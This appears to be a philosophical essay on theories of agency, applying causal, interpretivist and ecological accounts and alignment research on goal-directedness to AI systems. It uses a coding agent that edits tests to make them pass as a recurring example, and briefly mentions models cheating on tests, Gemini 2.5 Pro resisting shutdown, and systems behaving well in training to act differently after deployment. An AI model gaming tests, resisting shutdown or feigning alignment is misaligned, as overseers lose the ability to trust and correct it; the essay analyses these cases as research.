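The organisational account treats agency like oxygen, and the ecological account treats it like viscosity. Fulda sides with the ecological account. He proposes that scientists first use its concepts to establish what agency explains, and then look for the physical organisation that realises agency, such as closure of constraints in a cell. The physical organisation explains how agency is possible but doesn't define it. Physicists treated superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance, in a similar way, with one theory describing its large-scale behaviour and another describing the pairs of electrons that produce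 it.

Under this solution, the organisational side has to concede more, because its members must give up their definition. They have a reason to resist, since Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue in *Defining Agency* that attributions of agency based only on behaviour are much weaker than those based on studying the mechanism.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues begin with the rough idea that an agent does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions from this. Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary. Interactional asymmetry requires it to be an active source of what happens between the two. Normativity requires it to regulate the interaction by a norm that arises from its own organisation. They test the conditions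 on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

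Interactional asymmetry is the hardest to make precise. Energy use is a poor guide, because a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble telling a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by who changes the terms of the interaction:

- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
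- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in response to the states of both. The last equation describes the system changing some of those conditions, p, as the diver does by jumping. It applies only for a limited time and depends on the system alone.

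Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a network of interdependent processes that would run down if separated. The network must also adjust its dealings with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that these conditions do not require an agent to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues hope the definition will help people build artificial agents, and suggest that habits of behaviour could sustain one another much as chemical reactions do in a cell. But they do not count a system as an agent if it only satisfies norms set from outside, such as one that optimises an externally fixed function.

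### Trying the conditions on language models

Training a neural network looks like a clear case of such optimisation, because it reduces a loss function, a measure of error that engineers choose. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, accordingly conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. On their account, a model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. It fails normativity because it faces no risk of decay that it must act to avoid, and because the loss function is wholly external to its operations. It partly meets interactional asymmetry when engineers give it memory and tools, but otherwise it runs only when prompted. They distinguish an agent's actions from a model's "operations", which people interpret from outside as serving an end. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), which is about people's conversations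 with chatbots, still relies on their verdict.

The point about individuality is strong. It is unclear what would count as the individual in an AI system, since the same network can run many conversations at once, on hardware that would run any other program equally well.

The argument about the loss function is weaker. The loss function plays no part in the model's operation after training. The network keeps whatever training left in it, which may differ from what the engineers rewarded, as it did in the 2021 goal misgeneralisation experiments. The externally fixed function explains where those agents' goal came from, but it isn't the goal they pursued. Barandiaran and colleagues also accept that a norm can begin outside an individual, as social norms do, if the individual internalises it and is then affected by meeting it or failing to. A critic could say that a network internalises norms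 in training, when behaviour that scores badly tends to disappear. A defender would answer that engineers and their software keep the behaviour going, and that the network's habits don't sustain one another. Mossio and Bich would probably agree with the defender, since they find it "highly unlikely" that closure occurs outside biology. Researchers could investigate whether closure ever occurs in a network.

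Barandiaran and Almendros also claim that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This now looks doubtful, because in Ozer and Nti's experiments the models that cheated usually recognised in their own reasoning that a test contradicted the specification. They may not have cared about the contradiction in the way a living thing cares about its survival, but that is a separate claim.

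### Applying the two steps

Fulda's solution suggests a different way to study the coding agent that edits its tests, which is to ask first whether its behaviour shows the pattern of a goal. If the agent edited the tests in order to pass them, it should find another way to pass once the tests are on a separate server where it can't edit them, whereas an agent acting from habit should not. This comparison distinguishes a goal from a habit without settling whether the agent has an individuality of its own.

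Researchers could also vary the goal. This is difficult with a cheetah, but an engineer can ask the coding agent to make the program faster and ignore the tests. If the agent's behaviour then shifts towards whatever makes the program faster, this gives some support to the second counterfactual. The result would still be ambiguous, because the new instruction may have changed the agent's goal, or only what the agent had to do to achieve an unchanged goal of pleasing the engineer.

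Causal location requires finding what realises the goal, meaning the organisation in the network that makes it pursue that goal. This is hard even though engineers can read every number in a network, which is more complete access than any biologist has to a cell. A list of billions of numbers doesn't show which organisation is responsible.

The comparison with viscosity is less apt for AI systems. Engineers can usually ignore a fluid's molecules because different molecules produce the same flow. AI systems with different inner workings, such as the reward-seeker, the power-seeker and the kludge, may behave the same way in training and very differently afterwards. In principle, Fulda's first step would distinguish these systems, because they would act differently under other conditions. But researchers can't always create those conditions. They may need to study the mechanism to find out how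 a system would act under them, and so which goal to attribute to it.

For the unnamed state in the coding agent, researchers worked in the reverse order, first finding a pattern of activity inside the network and then working out what behaviour it predicted. The lenient grade of naturalism allows this, since it requires only a physical basis and an indispensable role in explanation. The ecological account is less open because its categories are goals, repertoires and affordances, and the state may not fit any of them.

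### Intrinsic and derivative goals

Fulda rules out artefacts before he applies his requirements. He says that guided missiles and thermostats have goals, but that these are derivative because designers gave them. He counts a system as an agent only if its goals are intrinsic, meaning that the system itself determines them. This definition is reasonable for a paper on organisms, which has no need to argue about computers. It becomes a problem if someone uses it to show that an AI system can't be an agent.

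Explanatory success, as Fulda describes it, doesn't rule out missiles as agents. A missile following a turning aircraft supports the same kind of counterfactual as a cheetah following a gazelle. In defending the ecological account, he says a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are "immanent to its gross ecological dynamics", not because they are physically inside it. The missile's goal shows up in its dynamics too. To exclude the missile, he has to appeal to the history of its goal or to its lack of self-maintenance, but in his own solution he says that physical organisation should not define agency.

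Nahas gives the best reason for treating artefacts differently. A knife has a purpose only because somebody made it or uses it to cut, so we can't understand the purposes of artefacts without already understanding agents. This is persuasive about knives, but it shows only that one kind of purpose depends on agents. People bred sheepdogs to herd, and a sheepdog still has the goal of keeping the flock together when its owner has gone home. Something people made for their own purposes could likewise have goals as well as a function.

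*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) also warns that definitions modelled on human agency exclude most animals as well as machines. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this by starting from simple cells, but a definition modelled on the cell could also wrongly exclude other kinds of agents.

The distinction between intrinsic and derivative goals could still be useful in a theory if it improved the theory's predictions. An organism's goals fit together because most of them help to keep it alive. Once we know that an animal feeds, we can predict that it will also rest and avoid injury. We cannot make similar predictions from a missile's goal. Applied to AI, this suggests that a system with only derivative goals would protect itself only when its task requires it, which agrees with Google DeepMind's account of why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. If an AI system protected itself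 across unrelated tasks, against clear instructions, that would be evidence of an intrinsic goal, regardless of who built the system. We could not draw that conclusion if we had defined artefacts as non-agents.

Even the lenient grade of naturalism requires more than explanatory success. Fulda requires every natural property to have a physical basis, and rejects any kind of emergence without one. He acknowledges that philosophers often call things natural because of their role in a scientific theory, whatever those things are made of. His condition makes no difference to the rival explanations of the coding agent, but it would prevent a property like consciousness, as Chalmers conceives it, from counting as natural, however much it explained. Someone who judged theories by explanatory success alone would treat the lack of a physical basis as strong evidence against such a property, given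 what physiologists have found, but would still examine the case for it.

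## Evaluating accounts of agency in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers mostly test accounts of agency against examples. A critic describes something that meets an account's conditions but plainly isn't acting, or something that acts without meeting them, and defenders then revise the account or dispute the example. Sometimes the example shows that the account fails to explain a difference in behaviour. In other cases, the critic's objection depends on a view about what exists, or about what an agent must be like, which no behaviour could confirm or refute. Anyone who wants to judge theories by explanatory success has to distinguish these two kinds of objection.

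### The causal theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory holds that beings act intentionally when their mental states cause what they do. Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus, and philosophers now often treat the causal view as obvious.

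Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief a primary reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that the pair both shows what appealed to Larry about the trip and caused him to make it. On this view, an action is a bodily movement that a primary reason causes and, under some description, makes sense of.

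Whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. A man who flips a switch may also turn on the light and alert a burglar he doesn't know about. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions, intentional only under the first two. Similarly, by editing the tests, a coding agent might intentionally make them pass and unintentionally cause customers to be overcharged.

Davidson's opponents argued that a desire is too closely tied to its action to cause it. Nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless they want or intend to signal one, whereas causes and effects are supposed to be logically independent. Davidson replied that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun is still separate from the burn.

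Davidson also had a positive argument. Larry may also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson thought that wanting a haircut could be the real reason only if that desire, and not the one for soda, caused Larry to go.

Some philosophers answer that goals explain actions without causing them. Suppose Mary likes asparagus and also thinks it healthy. If she would have eaten it even without liking it, but not if it had been unhealthy, then health was her reason. Fulda finds the same pattern in the cheetah's pursuit of a gazelle. Causal theorists will reply that something must make these counterfactuals true, and that Mary's mental states are the obvious candidates. Both sides predict the same eating habits, so observing what Mary eats can't settle the dispute.

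Later causal theorists added intentions, because someone can want clean teeth and believe that this requires a dentist without ever setting off to see one. In the version that is now standard, the desire and the belief cause an intention, which causes the movement.

### Deviant causal chains

Davidson himself described the best-known problem for his theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he doesn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

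The causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally and got the result he wanted, but he didn't intentionally kill his enemy by stampede.

Causal theorists have tried several repairs:

- Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, so that a fit of nerves can't come between them.
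- Christopher Peacocke and others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a climber who meant to drop the man would have released it differently. The unnerved climber wouldn't have.
- Harry Frankfurt looks at what happens during the action instead of what came before it. The agent must be guiding the movement as it unfolds.
- For cases like the pigs, Mele and Paul Moser require the result to come about roughly according to the agent's plan.

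The climber example shows a real failure of explanation in the simple theory. A climber who lets go deliberately and one who loses his grip from nerves could have the same desire and belief, but they would behave differently on a sticky rope. A theory that includes only the desire and belief can't predict this difference. We can see the problem without taking a view on what exists, and the sensitivity requirement fixes it by adding the missing counterfactuals.

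In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) thinks that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory and should identify agency by control. The two views may be closer than this suggests. Kieran Setiya, for example, describes guidance as a desire that keeps steering behaviour after starting it, so the desire still plays a causal role.

Nobody has yet given a definition of "caused in the right way" that everyone accepts, and Davidson doubted that anyone could. The lack of one matters a great deal for defining action in terms that don't mention action, but less for explaining behaviour, because the tests for sensitivity work without a finished definition.

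They would work on software too. Suppose the coding agent's goal of passing the tests leads it to attempt so many repairs that it loses track of its work. It then garbles a command, which happens to overwrite the three expected values. The goal caused the edit and the edit served the goal, but the agent wasn't cheating. If the engineer had moved the test file, a cheating agent would have looked for it, whereas the garbled command would still have used the old file path.

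### The disappearing agent

David Velleman raised a different complaint in 1992. In the standard story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. All this happens inside a person, but the person doesn't seem to do any of it.

Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His replies get sharper until the two part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had produced a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies sharper. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused the remarks, as the theory requires, but he seems to have played no part in either step.

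One reply is that the complaint is too demanding. Describing digestion in terms of acid and enzymes doesn't leave out the stomach, because the stomach digests by means of them. Likewise, a person acts when her desires and intentions produce her behaviour in the right way. Velleman's own solution also keeps the causal theory, but gives the agent's job to a further mental state, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its force to whichever motive offers the best reasons, and it played no part in the quarrel.

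*Agency and Alienation* draws the opposite lesson. It blames the problem on the naturalistic conception of explanation built into the standard story, and rejects the story as naturalists usually understand it. It argues that philosophers should recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits instead of searching for her among the workings of the mind. Some Kantians similarly hold that we have to study action from the agent's point of view.

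Velleman's complaint is partly that the standard story doesn't explain the difference between the man in the example and someone who had knowingly decided to end the friendship. The second person could have chosen a better moment, or dropped the plan on seeing a good reason to. The man in the example could do neither until he noticed what was going on. The extra desire that Velleman adds accounts for this difference.

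One complaint about explaining action only in terms of events is that this leaves no room for an agent, however well it predicts what people do. Those who make this complaint can reply that prediction was never the purpose. A woman deciding what to do can't just wait to see which of her desires turns out to be strongest, so a theory that describes only the strongest desire leaves out the deciding, which she has to do herself. This is a serious point about deliberation, but it doesn't help an observer choose between rival explanations of someone else's behaviour.

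### Agent causation

Roderick Chisholm (1964) restored the agent's role in explaining action by treating her as a cause in her own right. When a man moves a stone with a staff, the staff moves the stone, his hand moves the staff, and events in his muscles and brain move his hand. Chisholm held that the man himself causes the first of these brain events, and that nothing causes him to cause it. Timothy O'Connor has since defended a version in which this power emerges from the organisation of the brain and the agent uses it to bring about an intention.

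Critics often dismiss agent-causal theories as mysterious, but this charge conflates two objections. One is that agents themselves, as distinct from events inside them, cannot cause physical events. If causal closure holds, the agent adds nothing to what happens in the brain.

Erasmus Mayr (2011) replies that human agency isn't essentially different from other cases in which a substance is a cause. We say that the acid dissolved the zinc, and nobody finds this mysterious. O'Connor's version needs a bolder reply, because an emergent power that changes what happens in the brain conflicts with closure. O'Connor can say that closure is an empirical claim, and that nobody has tracked every event in a brain while a person makes a decision.

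The other objection, which goes back to C. D. Broad, is that citing the agent doesn't explain why the act happened when it did. Suppose a woman at a meeting raises her hand at five past ten. She was also there at ten o'clock, with the same power to raise it, so saying that she caused it doesn't explain why she raised it at five past ten rather than at ten. Nor does it explain why she raised her hand at all, because if she had kept it down, we could equally have said that she caused that.

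Defenders can appeal to her reasons and say that she raised her hand at that moment because the chair had called the vote and she supported the motion. O'Connor allows reasons to make some choices more likely than others. But then the call and her support explain the timing, and a causal theorist can cite both without positing the additional power.

A better reply is that other respectable explanations also leave timing open. Nothing seems to fix the moment when a radioactive atom decays, yet physicists still explain the decay by the instability of the nucleus. However, they can also use the half-life to predict how many atoms in a sample will decay within an hour. Agent causation would deserve the same respect if it supported predictions beyond those based on the agent's reasons. Some defenders would say that it was only meant to settle whose act it was, in which case it is no longer a rival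 explanation of what people do.

If we judge agent-causal theories only by how well they explain, the timing objection still applies. The objection about the physical world no longer rules them out, but the physiological evidence for causal closure is still a good reason to expect a version like O'Connor's to fail. For a coding agent, the explanation "the agent itself did it" is compatible with a goal, a habit, a careless character or an unnamed state, so it doesn't help us predict the next repair.

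### The intentional stance and Blockhead

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them lets us interpret its behaviour well. They don't look for a special cause of action. In the method Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat the system as rational, work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its needs or purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition.

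In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung shows why interpretivism doesn't attribute goals to everything. We can often predict a chess program better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. But supposing that a pocket calculator wants to calculate correctly adds nothing, because it has no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining when disturbed. Dung also answers the objection that interpretivism makes goals depend on the observer, arguing that the patterns of behaviour are objective and that an observer who ignored them would miss something.

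The most famous counterexample is Blockhead, a machine that Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. For that hour it converses as sensibly as a thoughtful person, so the intentional stance should predict it equally well, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

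Interpretivists reply that nobody could build Block's machine. There are far more possible conversations of that length than atoms in the observable universe, so any real machine that talks this well has to work differently, perhaps by keeping track of the world and reasoning about it. Block's defenders answer that an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition.

A good explanation of a system must predict what it would do under changed conditions, including changes inside the machine, as well as what it actually says. This lets us judge whether Blockhead has beliefs without assuming in advance that a mind must have the right kind of inner workings. If we delete one of Blockhead's stored conversations, it goes wrong only in that conversation and still talks normally in one that differs by a single word. By contrast, a woman who forgets that her train leaves at six will talk, pack and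 plan differently in many situations. The look-up explanation correctly predicts how Blockhead behaves after the deletion, and the belief explanation does not. An interpretivist can accept this result, but only by giving up the claim that outward behaviour settles whether a system has beliefs.

Critics similarly charge that language models memorise answers and stretch them to new questions with shallow rules. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein cite two experiments in reply, both on networks of the same general type. One network learned addition that wraps round, as on a clock face. At first it got all the training sums right and most new sums wrong, which suggests memorising. After much more training, it learned a general method, got the new sums right, and discarded the memorised answers. The other network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers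 left out of its training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, but it played those games just as well. These results show that such networks can get beyond memorising, but not that a chatbot, whose task is broader, has done so in any particular answer.

### Indispensability

List starts from the same explanatory success and draws a stronger conclusion, that agency is real. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, states the argument in two premises:

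1. Our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents who have goals, choose between options and control what they do. This picture is indispensable and compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations can't do without something, and it is compatible with the rest of science, we are at least provisionally justified in taking it to be real.

He asks us to imagine a passenger who tells one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and another, the next day, to go to King's Cross. Both drivers get the passenger there. A physicist would struggle to say what the trips have in common, since the drivers' brains, the cars and the routes all differ. We can easily say what they have in common once we suppose that each driver understood the request and intended to carry it out.

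A sceptic can accept all this and still call agency a useful fiction. List replies that we have no better guide to what is real than our best theories of the subject. We consult particle physics about electrons, but we don't call unemployment unreal just because quantum mechanics doesn't mention it. For agency, we should consult the sciences of human behaviour.

Another sceptic can say, with Jaegwon Kim, that the brain does all the causing. List answers with a precise version of the idea that a cause should be no more specific than it needs to be. He counts a mental state as the cause of an action if two things are true:

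- without that mental state, the person would not have performed the action;
- with that mental state, the person would also have performed it in similar circumstances.

When a committee member raises her arm to vote "yes", her intention to vote that way passes both tests, while the exact state of her neurons typically fails the first. List applies this reasoning to Benjamin Libet's experiments, which detected preparatory brain activity before people felt any intention to move. People could still cancel the movement after this activity began, so the activity didn't make the difference between moving and not moving.

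The condition that a theory be compatible with the rest of science could mean that the theory shouldn't contradict well-tested results, which is part of any sensible comparison of explanations. But it could also mean that everything must depend on the physical, which would reintroduce ontological naturalism. List doesn't have to choose between these readings, because he thinks that agency depends on physical processes anyway.

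Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Why Free Will Is Real*, a review of List's book, presents him as claiming that intentional explanations are simpler than any potential explanation from biology, chemistry or physics, and hold under more changes of circumstance. A more important limit is that this comparison is a weak test for an explanation of a coding agent, because explanations based on habits, characters or unnamed states can also be simpler than a description of voltages. To show that a goal is indispensable, we would have to compare it with alternatives like these. List allows that new work could make a category dispensable, and for AI systems that could happen soon.

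List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the argument to machines but departs from Dennett by suggesting that explanatory success can indicate agency without defining it, as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive. This accounts for Blockhead, because an indicator can be wrong. He would then ask whether we explain a system's actions better by citing its goals and representations or by citing the underlying algorithm. If citing goals and representations sometimes explains them better, the system has some control over what it does.

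### Applying the accounts to AI systems

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. To qualify for them, a model needs both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions for representation from rival theories. To count as representations, a model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and have arisen through a process of selection. In the Othello case, researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, although the network had never seen a board. In other experiments, researchers changed internal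 states and the output changed too. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world.

They leave the question about action open. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, writes a plan, runs tests and tries again when something fails. An interpretivist would naturally describe this behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. But they give three reasons for caution: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training may have produced competing tendencies with no overall order.

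These reasons aren't equally strong. The first concerns only where the goals came from, and a sheepdog's goal explains its behaviour even though people bred the dog to have it. The lack of memory depends on how engineers set up a product, and they can give an agent records that last between sessions. The patchwork is a rival explanation, because it predicts that the agent will drop or change its apparent goal when a small detail triggers a different tendency.

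Goldstein and Levinstein regard this kind of instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a good deal. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the differences, and the model may not always say what it believes.

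Defenders of the second reply could explain away almost anything unless they say what would count against it. If the model aims to please, its behaviour should change when users want something different. Rewording a request without changing what the user wants should make little difference, and a large difference would support the patchwork explanation. The idea of separate agents needs a similar test within a single session.

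Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, makes stability part of the definition of agency. On this account, a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and to the extent that it adapts robustly across a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward treats these as essentially the same condition, but a system can meet the first without meeting the second. For example, it is very useful to describe a chess program as having goals, even though it can do nothing outside chess.

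Researchers who think beliefs are internal representations that play the right role may get their answer sooner than interpretivists, because they can inspect everything inside a model. But both groups are looking for beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are too unlike existing minds for our concepts to apply, but set it aside for lack of space. Their tests can show that a model lacks desires, but the model might have something else that explains its behaviour just as well.

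Dung replaces the question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of five scores:

- goal-directedness, from merely seeking out certain states to choosing actions by the value of their outcomes;
- autonomy, the ability to start acting without someone's prompting and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without a human intermediary;
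- planning, the ability to coordinate decisions over time;
- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, for which it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

One system has more agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. Otherwise there is no overall ranking. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. A language model without tools has no efficacy, as Dung says, but a coding agent that changes files by itself has some.

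Goal-directedness is the most useful of the five for explaining edited tests, because Dung's distinction between its levels is also the distinction between a goal and a habit. A creature acting from habit has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, while one with goal-directed control represents the outcome and how much it values that outcome. Psychologists can tell these apart in rats by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant. Rats that press for the sake of the food press less, while rats that press from habit carry on. An engineer could similarly convince the coding agent that nothing depends on passing the tests any longer. If it still edited them, habit would be the better explanation.

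Dung defends the account by citing six virtues. It doesn't depend on where a system came from or what it is made of. It uses agency to explain things that intelligence and sentience don't already explain. It stays close to how people use the word, gives definite answers in most cases, and describes differences in detail. The account is the same whether readers take these virtues as evidence of what agency really is or only want a useful concept.

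Dung assumes that machine agency is conceptually possible, because an account that excluded all machines couldn't describe how they differ. Critics could object that this builds in the conclusion that machines can be agents, but he adds that researchers might still discover that agency needs a living body. That seems fair, and more open than excluding machines by definition.

Staying close to established usage is a riskier virtue. Dung allows departures from usage that bring enough theoretical benefit, but he drew all five dimensions from earlier work on agency. None of them specifically measures an unnamed state like the coding agent's tendency to change one of two conflicting documents. That tendency could slightly raise or lower the goal-directedness score, but a researcher who looked only at the scores would miss it.

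Among the accounts in the table, only agent causation depends heavily on which reading of naturalism we adopt.

| Account | Methodological naturalism: does it explain? | Ontological naturalism: can it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | The simple version fails on the climber; versions with sensitivity or guidance do better | Yes, if something physical realises beliefs and desires |
| Goals as explanations without causes | Predicts as well as the causal theory in cases like Mary's asparagus | Yes, if the pattern depends on something physical |
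| Agent causation | Leaves the timing of actions unexplained unless reasons do the work | Not in O'Connor's version if causal closure holds; Mayr's version may be acceptable |
| Interpretivism | Predicts well, but Blockhead shows the need to look inside | Yes, because the patterns are patterns in physical behaviour |
| List's indispensability argument | Supports agency for as long as no rival explains the behaviour better | Yes, because agency depends on physical processes |
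| Dung's five dimensions | Distinguishes goals from habits, but has no dimension for an unfamiliar kind of state | Yes, whatever the system is made of |

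## Tests that alignment researchers set for definitions of goal-directedness

Philosophers can leave open exactly how well a goal must explain a system's behaviour before the system counts as having that goal. Alignment researchers are less free to do so, because many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous start from the premise that it would pursue goals. Some researchers hoped to get a definition from the mathematics of rational choice, but that definition applied to every system. Attempts to repair it led to a set of tests for any replacement.

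### The triviality problem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet a few conditions, we can describe those choices as maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People who break such conditions can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. A trader can swap his apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for the original apple, leaving him three cents poorer. A very intelligent system would presumably avoid such losses. Many people therefore expected advanced AI to maximise expected utility, and took this to mean that it would pursue some goal relentlessly.

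In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the last step doesn't follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The research group AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that whatever history an agent's actions produce, the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other.

A small robot that moves one pace left or right along a corridor three times has eight possible histories. If it goes left, right, left, it is a perfect maximiser of the utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. The same construction works if the robot goes right three times, or if it tosses a coin before each move.

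Shah's own version also covers what the robot would have done in other circumstances. It awards a point for each action that follows the robot's policy, meaning its complete rule for responding to situations. (One commenter noticed that a robot might then gain by breaking its rule once, if this let it go on collecting points for longer. The cure is to award nothing after the first departure.)

As Grace (2021) argues, not all behavior threatens humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behavior can't show that AI is a threat.

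Defenders of the original argument reply that the construction doesn't matter in practice. Developers train AI systems by grading results, and a system that wasted energy running in circles would get poor grades, so training would remove any preference for circular histories. Shah can accept this, but then the reason to expect goals comes from how people train AI, not from the theorem about consistent choice. Other defenders would allow only utility functions that rate states of the world, such as a tidy room, and not whole histories. This blocks the construction, but Shah answers that nobody has shown in advance that an AI system would care only about states. People don't, since they care whether somebody kept a promise, and that depends on what happened earlier.

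Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses that the trivial utility functions mostly work by copying the behaviour into the function. Fernandez says we should ask instead whether maximising a utility function is the simplest good explanation of what the system does.

In the corridor, the function that rewards left-right-left is no simpler than a record of the three moves, because it contains that record. Hardly anything is simpler than a record of only three moves, but a goal can be simpler than a record that includes what the robot would do in other circumstances. Suppose a lamp lights up at one end of the corridor before each move. There are two possible sequences of lights by the robot's first move, four by its second and eight by its third, so a full record of its policy has 14 entries.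 If the robot always moves towards the light, the goal of getting nearer the lamp describes all 14 in a few words. For twenty moves, the record would need more than two million entries, but the description of the goal would stay the same. If the robot responded to the lamp arbitrarily, describing its policy would take the whole record.

A goal should be simpler than a record of the robot's behaviour, and it should also be a better explanation than any that mentions no goal. If the robot always goes left, "maximise the number of left moves" is a very short utility function, but "the motor runs only one way" is just as short. Nobody has settled how to measure simplicity for this purpose.

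### The five tests

In January 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what alignment researchers, philosophers and psychologists had written about goal-directedness, and drew five tests from it.

Because of the triviality problem, researchers require that goals be narrower than the set of all utility functions. Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, wants human well-being to count as a goal, but not choosing actions that start with the letter A. He admits that he has no general rule for separating the two. The reviewers would accept restrictions such as allowing only simple utility functions, or only those whose expected value the agent's actions can change, since a system should be able to affect how well its goal is met. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, drops utility functions and treats goals as made up of the system's own concepts.

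The reviewers also require that the more goal-directed a system is, the better explanations in terms of goals predict its behaviour compared with mechanical explanations. This requirement comes from Dennett's intentional stance and from the physicist Max Tegmark, who defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its cause. For example, a football player's run is easier to explain by her wanting to score, whereas the ball's path follows from the kick. Orseau and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of explanation on paths through simple simulated worlds.

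A more goal-directed system should also generalise better, adapting when its surroundings change. Psychologists have long distinguished goals from habits in this way. Shah's example is a pair of programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other, a simpler version of Blockhead, looks up each position in a table. They play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly while the table loses to any competent opponent.

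The reviewers found the requirement that more goal-directed systems consider longer timescales almost exclusively in writing about AI alignment. Psychologists and Dennett attribute goals even to a creature that plans no further ahead than its next meal. Alignment researchers, however, worry about systems that acquire resources for later use, or that behave well in training so they can do something else after deployment, and both behaviors require planning ahead.

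The reviewers divide competence into how much a system can achieve and how efficiently it acts. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one, and on Dennett's view they differ in their beliefs about the game. So a goal-directed system needs only enough ability to reveal its goal. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness, because someone taking the intentional stance predicts that a system will do whatever is rational given its beliefs.

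Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" make that last requirement less obvious. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. This is meant to get the job done without the side effects of extreme optimisation. A quantilizer is inefficient by design, but it may still reach its goal in most situations.

### How four proposals scored

The reviewers applied the tests to four proposals. These included Dennett's own version of the intentional stance and Fernandez's version, in which the system must be best explained as maximising a utility function. A third proposal, Ngo's, lists six traits that come in degrees: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, concern for large-scale effects, internal coherence and flexibility.

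Vanessa Kosoy's proposal is fully mathematical. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of expectations about the world ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies:

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

K of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. D measures how far the expectations ζ depart from a standard starting point ζ₀, and it is never negative. Roughly, the definition requires that anything that matches the system at its goal must be at least g bits more complicated than the goal.

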